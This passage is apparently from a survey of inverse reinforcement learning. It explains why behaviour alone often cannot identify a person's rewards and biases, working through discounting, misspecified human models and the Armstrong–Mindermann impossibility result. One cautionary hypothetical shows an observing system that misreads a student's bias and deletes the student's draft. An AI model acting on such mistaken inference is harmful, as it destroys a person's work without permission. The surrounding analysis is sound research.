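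The observer also has to know what the person expects each action to lead to. Economists usually assume that these expectations are accurate, which lets them estimate the expectations from what actually happened. Sometimes it makes more sense to assume the reward and infer the expectations. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. They then inferred what servers believed about how serve direction affects their chance of winning, and attributed the players' suboptimal choices to distorted beliefs.

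### Settling the reward

Economists faced these problems first. In 1987 John Rust studied when to replace the engines of city buses. Like the Danish tax on cars, the price of an engine had hardly varied. As O'Briant describes, Rust's method starts with a guess at the rewards, calculates the action values and choice probabilities that follow from it, compares those probabilities with the actual decisions, and then improves the guess. In 1993 Hotz and Miller shortened this method by calculating the differences in action value directly from the choice frequencies.

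Neither method removes the ambiguity caused by potential shaping. A problem with 1,000 states and five actions has 5,000 unknown rewards, but the policy determines only four independent log-odds per state, or 4,000 numbers. The missing 1,000 correspond to the potentials, one for each state. The usual remedy is to assume that the reward of one action in each state, the *anchor action*, is known. In a 2026 study of people reading serial fiction, which Rawat and Rust discuss, Lee and colleagues assumed that a reader who stops gets a reward of zero from then on. This let them separate enjoyment of the current episode from anticipation of later ones.

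Rawat and Rust warn that the choice of anchor is "far from innocuous". In the gym example, the state with the benefits has only one action, so the anchor has to be the reward there. Setting it to 30 and setting it to 0 both fit the choices perfectly, but we conclude that the person dislikes exercise in the first case and enjoys it in the second.

A second environment can replace this assumption with evidence. Suppose exercise now produces its benefits only half the time. For the person who dislikes exercise, its value falls from 11 to −16 + 0.5 × 27 = −2.5. With the same noise level of 10, they exercise 44% of the time instead of 75%. The person who enjoys exercise still goes 75% of the time. If going home is worth 0, the observer can write e for the reward from exercise and b for the reward from its benefits, and solve

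e + 0.9b = 11 and e + 0.45b = −2.5,

which gives e = −16 and b = 30. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics identify the reward up to a constant. If the environments are too similar, the method needs a great deal of data. Had the chance of benefits fallen only to 99%, the observer would need about 58,000 choices in each environment before the difference reached two standard errors.

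Another approach is to restrict the form of the reward. Potential shaping generally makes the reward depend on where an action leads, so assuming that the reward depends only on the current state rules out most alternatives. In 2018, Fu and colleagues used this assumption to recover a reward for a simulated four-legged robot, then disabled two of its legs. The robot learned to crawl using that reward, whereas a robot trained only to match the original behaviour failed completely. Their theoretical guarantee also requires that an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome. The assumption that reward depends only on the state is wrong for anyone who likes or dislikes the action itself, as the gym member does.

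Some predictions don't require the observer to find the right reward. If a health insurer pays the member 5 for each session, exercising becomes worth 16 under both explanations, and both imply that the member will exercise 83% of the time. Rawat and Rust cite recent work that identifies which predictions can be made without knowing the right reward. Predictions about a payment that doesn't change the dynamics are usually safer than predictions about a change in the effects of exercise.

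### Impatience as a known bias

So far the discount factor has described how the person weighs the future. It can also represent a bias, if the person is more impatient than they would like to be.

Suppose someone takes a reward of 10 now over a reward of 15 in three steps. If the person's discount factor is 0.8, the later reward is worth 15 × 0.8³ = 7.68 today, so the choice makes sense. An observer who assumed a factor of 0.9 would expect the person to wait, since 15 × 0.9³ is about 10.9. To explain the choice, the observer would have to conclude that the later reward is worth less than 10/0.9³, or about 13.7, when it arrives.

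Choice frequencies allow an estimate rather than only this limit. An observer who knows the noise level and the immediate reward of 10 can infer from them that the delayed option is worth 7.68 today. The observer then recovers the later reward of 15 using the correct discount factor of 0.8, but would estimate only 10.5 using 0.9.

Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.8, but they would rather weigh the future at 0.9. An observer who knows this can use 0.8 to recover the reward of 15, then use 0.9 to recommend waiting. As in the self-punishment model, knowing the distortion lets the observer recommend something the person usually doesn't choose.

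However, the correction depends on an anchor, the assumption that the person gets nothing from the decision to wait. Someone who got 7.68 immediately from deciding to wait, perhaps out of pride, and nothing three steps later would make the same choices. For that person, taking the 10 is better at either discount factor.

### When preferences reverse

Many experiments suggest that people discount *hyperbolically*, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). With k = 1, the plan to buy a membership and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than going home. After buying the membership, the person values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1 and would rather go home. Only exponential discounting, which multiplies the weight by the same factor at every step, never produces such reversals.

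A person with a given discount function may then stick to the plan, buy a membership and fail to use it, or foresee that failure and never buy one. Skalse and Abate therefore define three versions of the Boltzmann rule for people who discount in this way. They prove that behaviour generally isn't enough to identify the best policy, even when the observer knows the discount function.

For example, suppose the person always expects to follow whichever plan looks best now. A second person gets a reward of 1 from buying the membership, −1 from exercising and nothing afterwards. For both people, buying is worth 1 at the start and exercising is worth −1 at the gym, so they behave identically. Yet from the starting point, the first person's best plan is to buy and exercise, while the second person's is to buy and go home. With exponential discounting, two rewards that produce the same Boltzmann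 behaviour can't imply different best plans unless the environment changes.

### Learning the discounting and the reward together

Often the observer doesn't know how the person discounts. Abbring and colleagues study this problem using a common approximation to hyperbolic discounting, in which the weights on successive periods are 1, bδ, bδ², bδ³, .... Here δ is an ordinary discount factor, and b is a present-bias factor that reduces the weight of everything after the current period. They assume people correctly foresee their own future present bias. They prove that, even with an anchor action, exactly one reward function fits the choices for any values of b and δ. The choices alone therefore contain no evidence about how patient the person is.

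The observer can estimate how much a person weighs the future by finding something that affects future rewards but not the current one. For example, the chance of a sale next week shouldn't change how much a shopper enjoys margarine bought today. If a higher chance of a sale makes the shopper more likely to wait, the reason must be its effect on future rewards. Suppose the higher chance raises the expected future value of waiting by 5 noise levels and the log-odds of waiting by 4. The weight on the next period is then 4/5, or 0.8.

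This gives only the product bδ, so separating b from δ requires evidence about later periods. Abbring and colleagues prove that two suitable restrictions usually leave a finite number of possible pairs of b and δ, with a maximum that depends on the number of periods or states. Each pair comes with its own reward function. In their simulations, the data determined the product precisely but the separate factors poorly. For example, a person with no present bias (b = 1, δ = 0.81) and a person with present bias (b = δ = 0.9) both give the next period a weight of 0.81. The first gives the period after that a weight of about 0.66, and the second about 0.73.

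Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, proves that changes in choice frequencies over time can identify b, δ and the reward function when the process has a known end. Choices in the last period depend only on immediate rewards because there is no future left to consider. If those rewards were the same in earlier periods, any difference in behaviour must come from how the person weighed the future. Abbring and colleagues allow rewards to change freely from one period to the next, so the same records do not identify their model without further restrictions.

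According to Rawat and Rust, Yao and colleagues showed in 2024 that an observer can identify both rewards and discount factors by watching experts who share the same rewards but have different planning horizons. As with the pooled data in Petralia's model, the observer must know that the rewards are shared.

Abbring and colleagues think that preference reversals would be better evidence of present bias. In Richard Thaler's classic example, people who prefer one apple today to two tomorrow tend to prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. The first choice alone could reflect ordinary impatience, but exponential discounting can't explain both. People who foresee such reversals may also restrict their own future options, for example by locking up their savings, even though doing so brings no immediate benefit. Abbring and colleagues knew of no formal method that used this behaviour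 to identify a model of dynamic choice.

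## What a correct or slightly wrong model of the bias is worth

A person who expects to give in to temptation may take a longer route to avoid it, and the detour is evidence of what they want. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a learning system that uses such evidence. It observes someone walking through a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain.

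Suppose the walker discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, a donut is worth 10, a café meal is worth 16, and the café is two steps beyond one of the donut shops. Five steps before that shop, the donut is worth 10/6, or about 1.7, and the meal is worth 16/8 = 2, so the walker heads for the café. One step before the shop, the donut is worth 10/2 = 5 and the meal only 16/4 = 4. A *naive* walker, who didn't foresee this change, stops for a donut. A *sophisticated* walker with the same tastes foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

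The naive walker's route would be odd for someone who simply preferred donuts, because the other branch was closer to the start, and for someone who simply preferred the café, because they would have kept walking. The system uses Bayes' rule to weigh many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise, favouring those that make the observed route likely. This leaves two explanations. Either the walker chooses very erratically, or they are naive and like the café somewhat more than donuts, but not so much more that they would have resisted the donuts.

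False beliefs could also explain the walkers' behavior. The naive walker may not have known that the closer donut shop was open. The sophisticated walker may have been heading for the noodle shop without knowing that it was closed.

These walkers were fictional, so Evans and colleagues compared the system's conclusions with people's intuitions. They told 120 people that the walker knew the town and showed them earlier trips to the café. This group rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. Without that background, another 71 people more often mentioned false beliefs or a plain preference, and the system also scored those explanations higher.

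In the last experiment, 50 people saw three trips, two of which ended at a donut shop and one at the café after a detour. Of these, 54% thought the walker preferred the café, and the system gave this a probability of 59%. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts. The match suggests that the system infers preferences somewhat as people do, but the people were almost evenly split, and nobody could check who was right. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends this work by modeling people's attention.

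### Measuring how much a bias reveals

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people whose rewards they knew, so they could measure how accurate an observer's conclusions were. They point out that an experiment with real people would be circular, because checking an inferred reward requires knowing the person's true reward, and finding that out requires assumptions about the person's biases.

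They describe each bias as a change to the *Bellman update*, a formula that a planner applies repeatedly until the value of every state settles:

V(s) ← max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)].

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. A rational person uses the formula as it stands, and a biased person changes one part of it.

| Part that changes | Bias | What the simulated person does |
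|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Boltzmann noise | Takes better actions more often, but not always |
| Probabilities | Illusion of control | Treats likely outcomes as more certain than they are |
| Probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Overestimates the chance of good or bad outcomes |
| Reward | Prospect bias | Feels each extra gain or loss less, and can weigh losses more than gains |
| Sum | Extremal bias | Cares about the best moment rather than the total |
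| Discounting | Myopic discounting | Uses too low a discount factor |
| Discounting | Short horizon | Ignores everything after a fixed number of steps |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts the near future more steeply than the far future |

Each bias has a number that sets its strength. Some settings reverse the bias, so that a person underestimates their control, for example.

Chan and colleagues generated 20 random environments, each with 10 states and two actions per state. Three of the states gave a reward, each with four possible values, making 4³ = 64 possible reward functions. An observer who knew the environment and the exact bias watched the person take 3, 15 or 30 steps, then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each reward function.

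The measure of accuracy was *log loss*, −ln p, where p is the probability the observer gives the true reward function. Log loss is 0 when the observer is certain of the true reward function, and ln 64, or about 4.16, when the observer gives each of the 64 candidates equal probability.

With enough data, every bias except prospect bias had at least one setting from which the observer learned more than from rational behaviour. After 30 steps, the most informative setting was fairly strong optimism, followed by treating all possible outcomes as almost equally likely, and then by a little Boltzmann noise. These were the best settings from a range, and many others, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. The experiment therefore shows that a bias can help the observer, but not that a typical bias does.

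### The short-sighted driver

A bias helps when it makes behaviour depend more on the reward. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated driver who has to merge into traffic. An observer doesn't know how much the driver cares about speed and considers four possible reward functions.

A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars under all four rewards. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead does the same if speed matters little to them, but leaves the road to overtake the car in front if it matters enough. We can therefore infer something about the short-sighted driver's reward from their behaviour, but almost nothing about the far-sighted driver's.

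| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Reduction from observing the driver |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 |

With four equally likely candidates, the observer starts with a log loss of ln 4, or about 1.386. Behaviour that divides the candidates into two pairs reduces this by ln 2, or about 0.693, which is close to the result for three steps. The reduction for five steps is what we would expect if the behaviour separated one candidate from the other three.

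These results depend on the short list of candidates. In the random environments, for example, every candidate gave zero reward outside three states. This excludes most of the alternatives that potential shaping would produce, which usually put rewards in other states. By contrast, Skalse and Abate allowed every reward function when they showed that knowing how a person discounts isn't enough to identify the best policy. Their proof covers nearly every environment in which episodes have a limited length. The one exception is when the weight the person gives the next step equals the exponential discount factor that defines the best policy.

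### Mistaking a bias for noise

Chan and colleagues then had the observer assume that every biased person followed the Boltzmann rule. This assumption harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep the original probabilities.

Evidence can increase the log loss if the observer misreads it. For example, if the observer gives the true reward function a probability of 1/64 before watching the person and 1/1,000 afterward, the log loss rises from 4.16 to 6.91.

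One of their examples is a small grid with one reward near the bottom and another near the top. A person who plans at most four steps ahead can't take the top reward into account, so they go to the bottom one however good the top one is. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule concludes that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one. Watching the person longer makes the observer more confident of this, although the behaviour contains no information about the top reward.

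The observer could avoid such mistakes with an imperfect model. Knowing the right type of bias but not its strength was often enough to do much better than with the Boltzmann rule. The observer also did better than with the Boltzmann rule when it assumed the wrong type of short-sightedness, either a low discount factor when the person had a short horizon or the reverse. In the grid example, assuming either a short horizon or a low discount factor would make the observer less sure that the person had rejected the top reward.

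An approximate model mainly protects the observer from serious mistakes. Chan and colleagues say that learning more from a biased person than from a rational one still requires a precise model. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites their work in support of modelling irrationality, but treats bias as dependent on the responses people are judging.

### How a tiny error can ruin the inference

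In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a nearly correct model of a person leads to a nearly correct reward. They measured the model's error by the *KL divergence*, the average of ln(true probability / assumed probability) over the actions the person takes. It is zero if the model is exactly right.

Their first theorem applies to any problem with a continuous range of actions, any assumed model and any finite set of observations. However small an error we allow in the model, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by less than that in every state and for every reward, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. The error doesn't depend on an unlucky sample, because every observed action is the one the person was most likely to take.

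The proof relies on a very narrow spike of probability. In an example by Hong and colleagues, the person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the reward depends on an unknown θ, also between 0 and 1. The reward favours high numbers when θ is high and low numbers when it is low. The observer assumes the Boltzmann rule, sees the person pick 0.9, and infers that θ is close to 1.

But suppose that people with θ below 0.001 are a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a number within an interval 10⁻¹⁵ wide around 0.9. They do so only about once in a million choices, so the model predicts their behaviour almost exactly. Yet once the observer has seen 0.9, a θ below 0.001 is by far the best explanation, and the observer's estimate is wrong by almost the full range.

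Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the person's peculiarity would have to coincide with exactly the actions the observer recorded.

### When the error stays small

Their second theorem gives a condition that rules out such cases. For both the real person and the model, the log probability of every action must curve downwards as the reward parameters change, with a curvature of at least some positive number c. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most 2/c times the average KL divergence over the states the person visits.

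For a Boltzmann choice between two options, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first option and the difference in value is measured in units of the noise level. If the possible rewards keep p between 10% and 90%, c is 0.09 and 2/c is about 22. If p can range from 1% to 99%, 2/c is about 202. The guarantee is therefore weakest for people who almost always make the same choice.

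The condition also excludes some structured biases, because it does not allow an option's probability to fall and then rise again as its reward increases. Petralia's self-punishment model violates the condition. Suppose the canteen customer grows to like pizza more, while their feelings about pasta and salad and their pattern of self-punishment stay the same. They eat pizza at 60% of lunches when it is their least favourite dish, 10% when it is in the middle, and 30% when it is their favourite. The second theorem's guarantee therefore does not apply to an observer who overlooks self-punishment.

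For people who discount the future too much, Hong and colleagues show that the KL divergence is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor, but this limit can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, a true discount factor of 0.8 and an assumed one of 0.9, the limit is 50. At a KL divergence that high, the model could underestimate the probability of the person's typical action by a factor of e⁵⁰.

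The experiments are more reassuring, because the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the KL divergence and without sudden jumps. In three grid worlds, a simulated person could stop at a nearby point with a reward of 1 or cross more dangerous ground to a goal with an unknown, larger reward. Some simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping, and others discounted the future too heavily.

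The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position from the flight. Some simulated pilots misjudged the power of the engines, and others had not finished learning to fly. Each learner's skill stayed fixed while the observer watched, whereas real learners improve. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modelling people's suboptimal behaviour generally assumes a fixed policy.

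Hong and colleagues also recorded 10 people playing the game. These players didn't allow enough for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, then gave the observer a series of models that mixed this policy with nearly optimal play. The more closely the model resembled the players, the more accurately the observer located the pad. This is evidence that a partly correct model can be useful, but the observer had to find only one number, which made the task easier. The researchers also built the improved models from the policy they were trying to match, which nobody could do for a person whose biases were unknown.

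### Exactly which mistakes are safe

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which wrong models still give the right answer. They assume that the observer has unlimited data and that any reward function is possible.

| Model the observer assumes | What the person must do for the observer to find the best policies | What the person must do for the observer to rank all policies correctly |
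|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Take every action sometimes, and the best actions most often | Follow the Boltzmann rule, with any noise level |
| Maximum-entropy | No simple description | Follow the maximum-entropy rule, with any noise level |
| Optimal | Behave optimally and use every action that ties for best | Nothing is enough |

Of the three, the Boltzmann rule tolerates the most error in the observer's model. Suppose a person takes the best action 70% of the time and otherwise picks at random. An observer who wrongly assumes the Boltzmann rule will still find this person's best policy, though not necessarily the second best, because the best action is still the most common one. Random errors usually preserve this condition, but a structured bias may not. The condition fails for the canteen customer under self-punishment, who eats their favourite dish at only 30% of lunches.

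All the conditions in the table require the observer to know the discount factor and the effects of each action. If the observer is wrong about either, none of these models guarantees that the observer will find the best policies. In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected that a small error of this kind would lead to a similar reward function, but left the question to future work.

Skalse and Abate returned to it in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), using a distance based on how two reward functions rank policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same and 1 if they are opposite, and most pairs of unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. They prove that if the discount factor is wrong by any amount, the error in the reward cannot be guaranteed to stay below any limit under 0.5. The same is true if the model is wrong about where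 an action leads, even for a single action in a single state.

The cause is again potential shaping. Suppose a person can go directly to a destination or stop on the way, and doesn't mind which. Their discount factor is 0.90, but the observer believes it is 0.91. Under the observer's model, a reward of 910 for going to the stop and −1,000 for leaving it fits the person's indifference, because 0.91 × 1,000 = 910. At the person's real discount factor, the stop appears to be worth 910 − 900 = 10, and scaling up both rewards can make this error arbitrarily large.

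An error about the effects of actions can even reverse the inferred ranking. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid where someone who tries to move right is equally likely to go straight right, up and right, or down and right. Suppose a person gets a reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal move. They try to move right because the average reward is 1. An observer who thinks the grid isn't slippery concludes that they like moving straight right, the one outcome they dislike.

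### Why the theorems and the experiments disagree

Skalse and Abate's guarantees must hold for every possible reward function, so a single counterexample breaks them. Hong and colleagues' second theorem concerns the average error and assumes that only one reward fits the data. In their experiments, the unknown reward was a single number. This ruled out explanations like the one with 910 and −1,000, which adds reward in one place and subtracts it in another.

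The earlier choice between 10 now and 15 in three steps shows how much this freedom matters. An observer who knows that waiting brings no other reward, but assumes a discount factor of 0.81 instead of the true 0.80, estimates the later reward at about 14.5 instead of 15. An observer who doesn't know what else waiting brings could arrive at any estimate.

Skalse and Abate discuss this possible solution themselves. If the true reward function is probably simple, and the observer considers only simple ones, a small error in the model of the bias may do little harm. But the observer then has to be right about what kind of reward function to expect, and the choices may not reveal a mistake in that expectation.

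The two groups also measure errors differently. Skalse and Abate object that two reward functions can have similar parameters and still rank all policies in opposite ways. But their own measure ignores how much is at stake. Suppose one person prefers pizza to pasta by a thousandth of the noise level, and another prefers pasta by the same amount. The first chooses pizza 50.025% of the time and the second 49.975%. The distance between their rewards is 1 because they rank the dishes in opposite orders, but serving either person the wrong dish would hardly matter.

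Skalse and Abate show that, for the Boltzmann rule, the error stays below a chosen limit exactly when the person behaves like a Boltzmann chooser whose reward function is within that limit of the person's own. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar assumption about people who are slightly mistaken about their task. Under this assumption, the inferred reward works about as well in a new environment as the person's own behaviour does, apart from sampling error. More demonstrations reduce the sampling error but do not remove the error caused by the person's mistake.

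### What better knowledge is worth to a recommender

Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, ran a much larger simulation, in which 250 travellers in a synthetic city chose a leisure activity after work each day. The travellers decided in five different ways: some maximised expected utility, some minimised regret, some gave extra weight to losses, some took the first acceptable option, and some repeated their previous choice.

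A standard recommender ranked places by features such as popularity, ratings and distance, with a small adjustment for each traveller's past feedback. Other versions withheld suggestions that seemed likely to leave the traveller worse off. An "oracle" had access to every traveller's true preferences.

| System | Average net benefit per trip | Trips whose costs exceeded their benefits |
|---|---|---|
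| No recommendations | 0.052 | 41.5% |
| Standard recommender | 0.089 | 36.7% |
| Best filtered recommender | 0.242 | 22.8% |
| Oracle | 0.377 | 17.6% |

The standard recommender left 39.7% of travellers worse off than they would have been without it, and 43.8% better off. The best filter withheld suggestions that fell too far short of the best available option. It closed about half the gap between the standard recommender and the oracle, though Uğurel and Yabe put it at roughly two thirds.

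The benefits depended on how travellers made decisions. The oracle increased the average benefit by 0.263 for travellers who gave extra weight to losses, but by only 0.091 for those who maximised utility. The standard recommender made the utility maximisers worse off, probably because they already chose well and its suggestions drew them away from better options.

This simulation measures the value of knowing people's preferences rather than the value of modelling their biases. The oracle received the preferences directly, and the filtered recommenders learned from how satisfied travellers were after each trip. None of the systems had to infer preferences from choices alone, so none had to identify which of the five ways of deciding had produced those choices.

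## Why behaviour cannot reveal an unknown bias and an unknown reward together

Every observer who has recovered a person's preferences so far knew something in advance about how that person turns preferences into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing everything the person does can't replace this knowledge without further assumptions, because very different combinations of bias and reward explain the same behaviour perfectly. They also argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help.

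### Any reward fits any behaviour

A *planner* is a map from reward functions to policies. It represents how an agent turns what it wants into actions, including every bias. A *planner-reward pair* (p, R) is *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so more behavioural data would not remove the difficulty.

The first theorem in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function.

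In the canteen, this planner chooses pizza 30% of the time, pasta 10% and salad 60%, whatever the true preference. One example is the customer who notices only one dish at each lunch. To calculate how likely a policy is under a given reward function, the observer has to average over planners, which requires assigning each planner a probability before seeing any behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from facts about what is.

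Not knowing the reward can be costly. The *regret* of a policy is the amount by which its expected reward falls short of the best policy's. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017, for a related problem, that whatever policy an assistant follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. The proof uses a reward function and its negative:

1. Let D be the largest possible regret, and suppose it occurs for a bad policy under the reward function R. The best and worst policies under R then differ by D.
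2. The assistant's policy earns something between these two. If it falls in the lower half, its regret under R is at least D/2.
3. If it falls in the upper half, consider −R. The bad policy is now the best one, and the assistant's policy is at least D/2 below it.

Suppose an assistant must serve pizza or salad, and each dish is worth between −1 and 1 to the customer. The largest possible regret is 2, and an assistant who always serves pizza could incur that much. Tossing a coin limits the regret to 1, half the maximum. Watching the customer first can't improve this guarantee, because every reward function remains compatible with what the customer does.

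### Why more environments do not help

Watching the gym member in a second gym revealed that they disliked exercise (−16) and enjoyed its benefits (30), but only because the observer knew that the member followed the Boltzmann rule.

If the observer doesn't know the rule, the same choices can fit opposite rewards. A second person could have rewards of the opposite sign, 16 for exercising and −30 for its benefits, and plan as if the sign of every reward were reversed. This person would exercise 75% of the time in the first gym and 44% in the second, just like the original member. Observing them both in a third gym wouldn't distinguish them, because they make the same choices everywhere. Asking them what they want wouldn't either, because an answer is also an action that depends on both the person's rewards and the unknown rule.

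Even a much narrower class of planners leaves too many unknowns to recover from behaviour. Suppose the observer knows that a person maximises total discounted reward, but doesn't know the discount factor or what the person expects each action to lead to. With 10 states and two actions, the policy provides 10 independent numbers, while Rawat and Rust count 211 unknowns, even with one reward fixed in each state.

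### The argument from simplicity

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. They describe three pairs that fit any policy π and are nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits it.

| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about the person |
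|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | They want nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | They never make a mistake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | They always do the worst thing possible |

We get π from any compatible pair by applying its planner to its reward function. This step takes very little code, so a compatible pair can't be much simpler than π. We can write each of the three pairs in the table as a program for π plus a few extra lines, so all three are nearly as simple as a compatible pair can be.

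The fourth pair negates both the true planner and the true reward. Let −p be the planner that responds to any reward function as p responds to its negative. If (p, R) is compatible with π, then so is (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel. The gym member with reversed rewards is an example. The negated pair is about as complex as the original, so simplicity gives no strong reason to prefer either.

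Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's prior probability. A pair of bias and reward that takes 20 more bits to describe than another therefore starts out about a million times less likely, and no observation can change this ratio if both pairs predict the same behaviour. So it matters how complex a pair has to be to match our own judgements about what people want and where they go wrong.

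Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible pairs are much more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible planner has to contain the details of every bias. For example, people who have just thought about the last digits of their social security number bid more for goods if the digits are high, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair must also include answers to questions that people disagree about. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people sometimes change their minds about which choice is rational when they hear an argument. These answers are extra information that the policy doesn't contain.

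### How well the argument holds up

Complexity depends on the programming language. In a language that encoded the sensible pair as the single symbol "0", that pair would be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by calling a language reasonable only if converting any pair into a degenerate or sign-flipped one adds little length. Although this condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, ordinary programming languages meet it, since a greedy planner is a loop that remembers the best action so far.

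The conjecture is the weaker step. We could use a similar construction in physics, replacing the laws of nature with a "law" that outputs the history of the universe whatever the initial conditions. This doesn't make physicists doubt their laws. If the shortest way to describe the history is to state the real laws and the initial conditions, the replacement law has to contain both, so it can't be much shorter than the two together.

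The same may be true of people. If the shortest program for someone's behaviour represents what they want and works out actions from it, then the sensible pair is also close to the minimum length, and simplicity favours neither it nor the degenerate pairs. If the shortest program works in some other way, perhaps by simulating neurons, then dividing it into a planner and a reward takes extra information, and the degenerate pairs are simpler. Nobody has shown which is the case, so it is unproved that simplicity favours the wrong answer. The sign-flipped pair is a problem in both cases, and counting minus signs doesn't rule it out, because a program that minimises harm is no longer than one that maximises benefit.

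Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than the policy. Requiring only a simple planner or only a simple reward function doesn't help either, since each degenerate pair has one or the other. Requiring the two to be equally complex might still allow a mixture of degenerate pairs, each covering some of the states.

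A prior over human psychology would help more than a prior over programs. Psychologists have good reason to think that people usually pursue what they want and make certain kinds of mistakes, so an observer could give almost no probability to someone who reliably seeks the worst outcome. Evans and colleagues used this kind of prior for their walkers in the small town. It helps less when both explanations are psychologically believable, as self-punishment and temptation are.

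### A distortion class is a restriction on planners

Petralia's theorem and Armstrong and Mindermann's don't conflict, because they allow different planners. If C is the set of planners that the observer considers possible, the observer can't rule out any reward function R for which

p(R) = π for some p in C.

When C contains a single planner, only the reward is unknown, and the remaining ambiguity is the kind that potential shaping causes, but when C contains every planner, behaviour cannot rule out any reward function.

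The self-punishment model lies between these extremes. Its planners differ only in how often they demote a given number of items, so most tables fit none of them. When a table does fit, usually only one planner and one ranking could have produced it. A model that allows every planner can fit any table.

Self-punishment and temptation are negatives of each other, so an observer who allows both always faces a sign-flipped pair. The same problem arises with any class of planners that contains −p whenever it contains p. To distinguish a preference from its opposite, an observer must exclude some planners on grounds other than the person's behaviour.

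### Learning the planner from examples

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) looked for assumptions weak enough to cover many biases but strong enough to avoid this result. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. An observer who wrongly attributed this behaviour to a preference for immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

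Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. Each of their two methods adds another assumption. In the first, the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, learns from those how the person plans, and uses this to infer the rewards in the rest. The second assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trains a neural network to imitate simulated optimal planners, then adjusts the network and the inferred rewards to fit the person's behaviour.

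They tested both methods on 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Of six simulated people, one planned optimally, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident, one was underconfident, and two discounted hyperbolically, one naive and the other sophisticated. Another six planned in the same ways but with Boltzmann noise. Each method received 8,000 demonstrations, and the first was given the rewards for 7,000 of them. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that an optimal planner earned when it used the inferred rewards.

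| Method | People without noise | People with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann behaviour | 75% | 85% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting near optimal | 87% | 86% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, with no such start | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimal behaviour | 96% | 48% |

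Both methods did better on average than a network with a fixed assumption, but using a network instead of an exact planner lowered performance. For the optimal person, the exact planner earned 98% of the maximum and the two methods earned 86% to 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the planner. That fits their results for people without noise, but with noise the learned planners did far better than the exact one.

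The method with no near-optimal start shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. Shah and colleagues moved the walls of the grids, kept the rewards the same, and asked each method to predict what people would do. This method made the best predictions for all 12 people, getting 62% to 73% of actions right, although its inferred rewards were almost worthless. The exact planner got only 20% to 26% right. Accurate predictions, even in new environments, therefore do not show that a system has found the right reward.

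Both of the successful methods need information that behaviour doesn't provide, either what the person wanted in the first 7,000 tasks or that the person is nearly optimal. Both also assume that the person's bias is the same across tasks. Shah and colleagues describe this assumption as strong, because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

### Decisions under uncertainty

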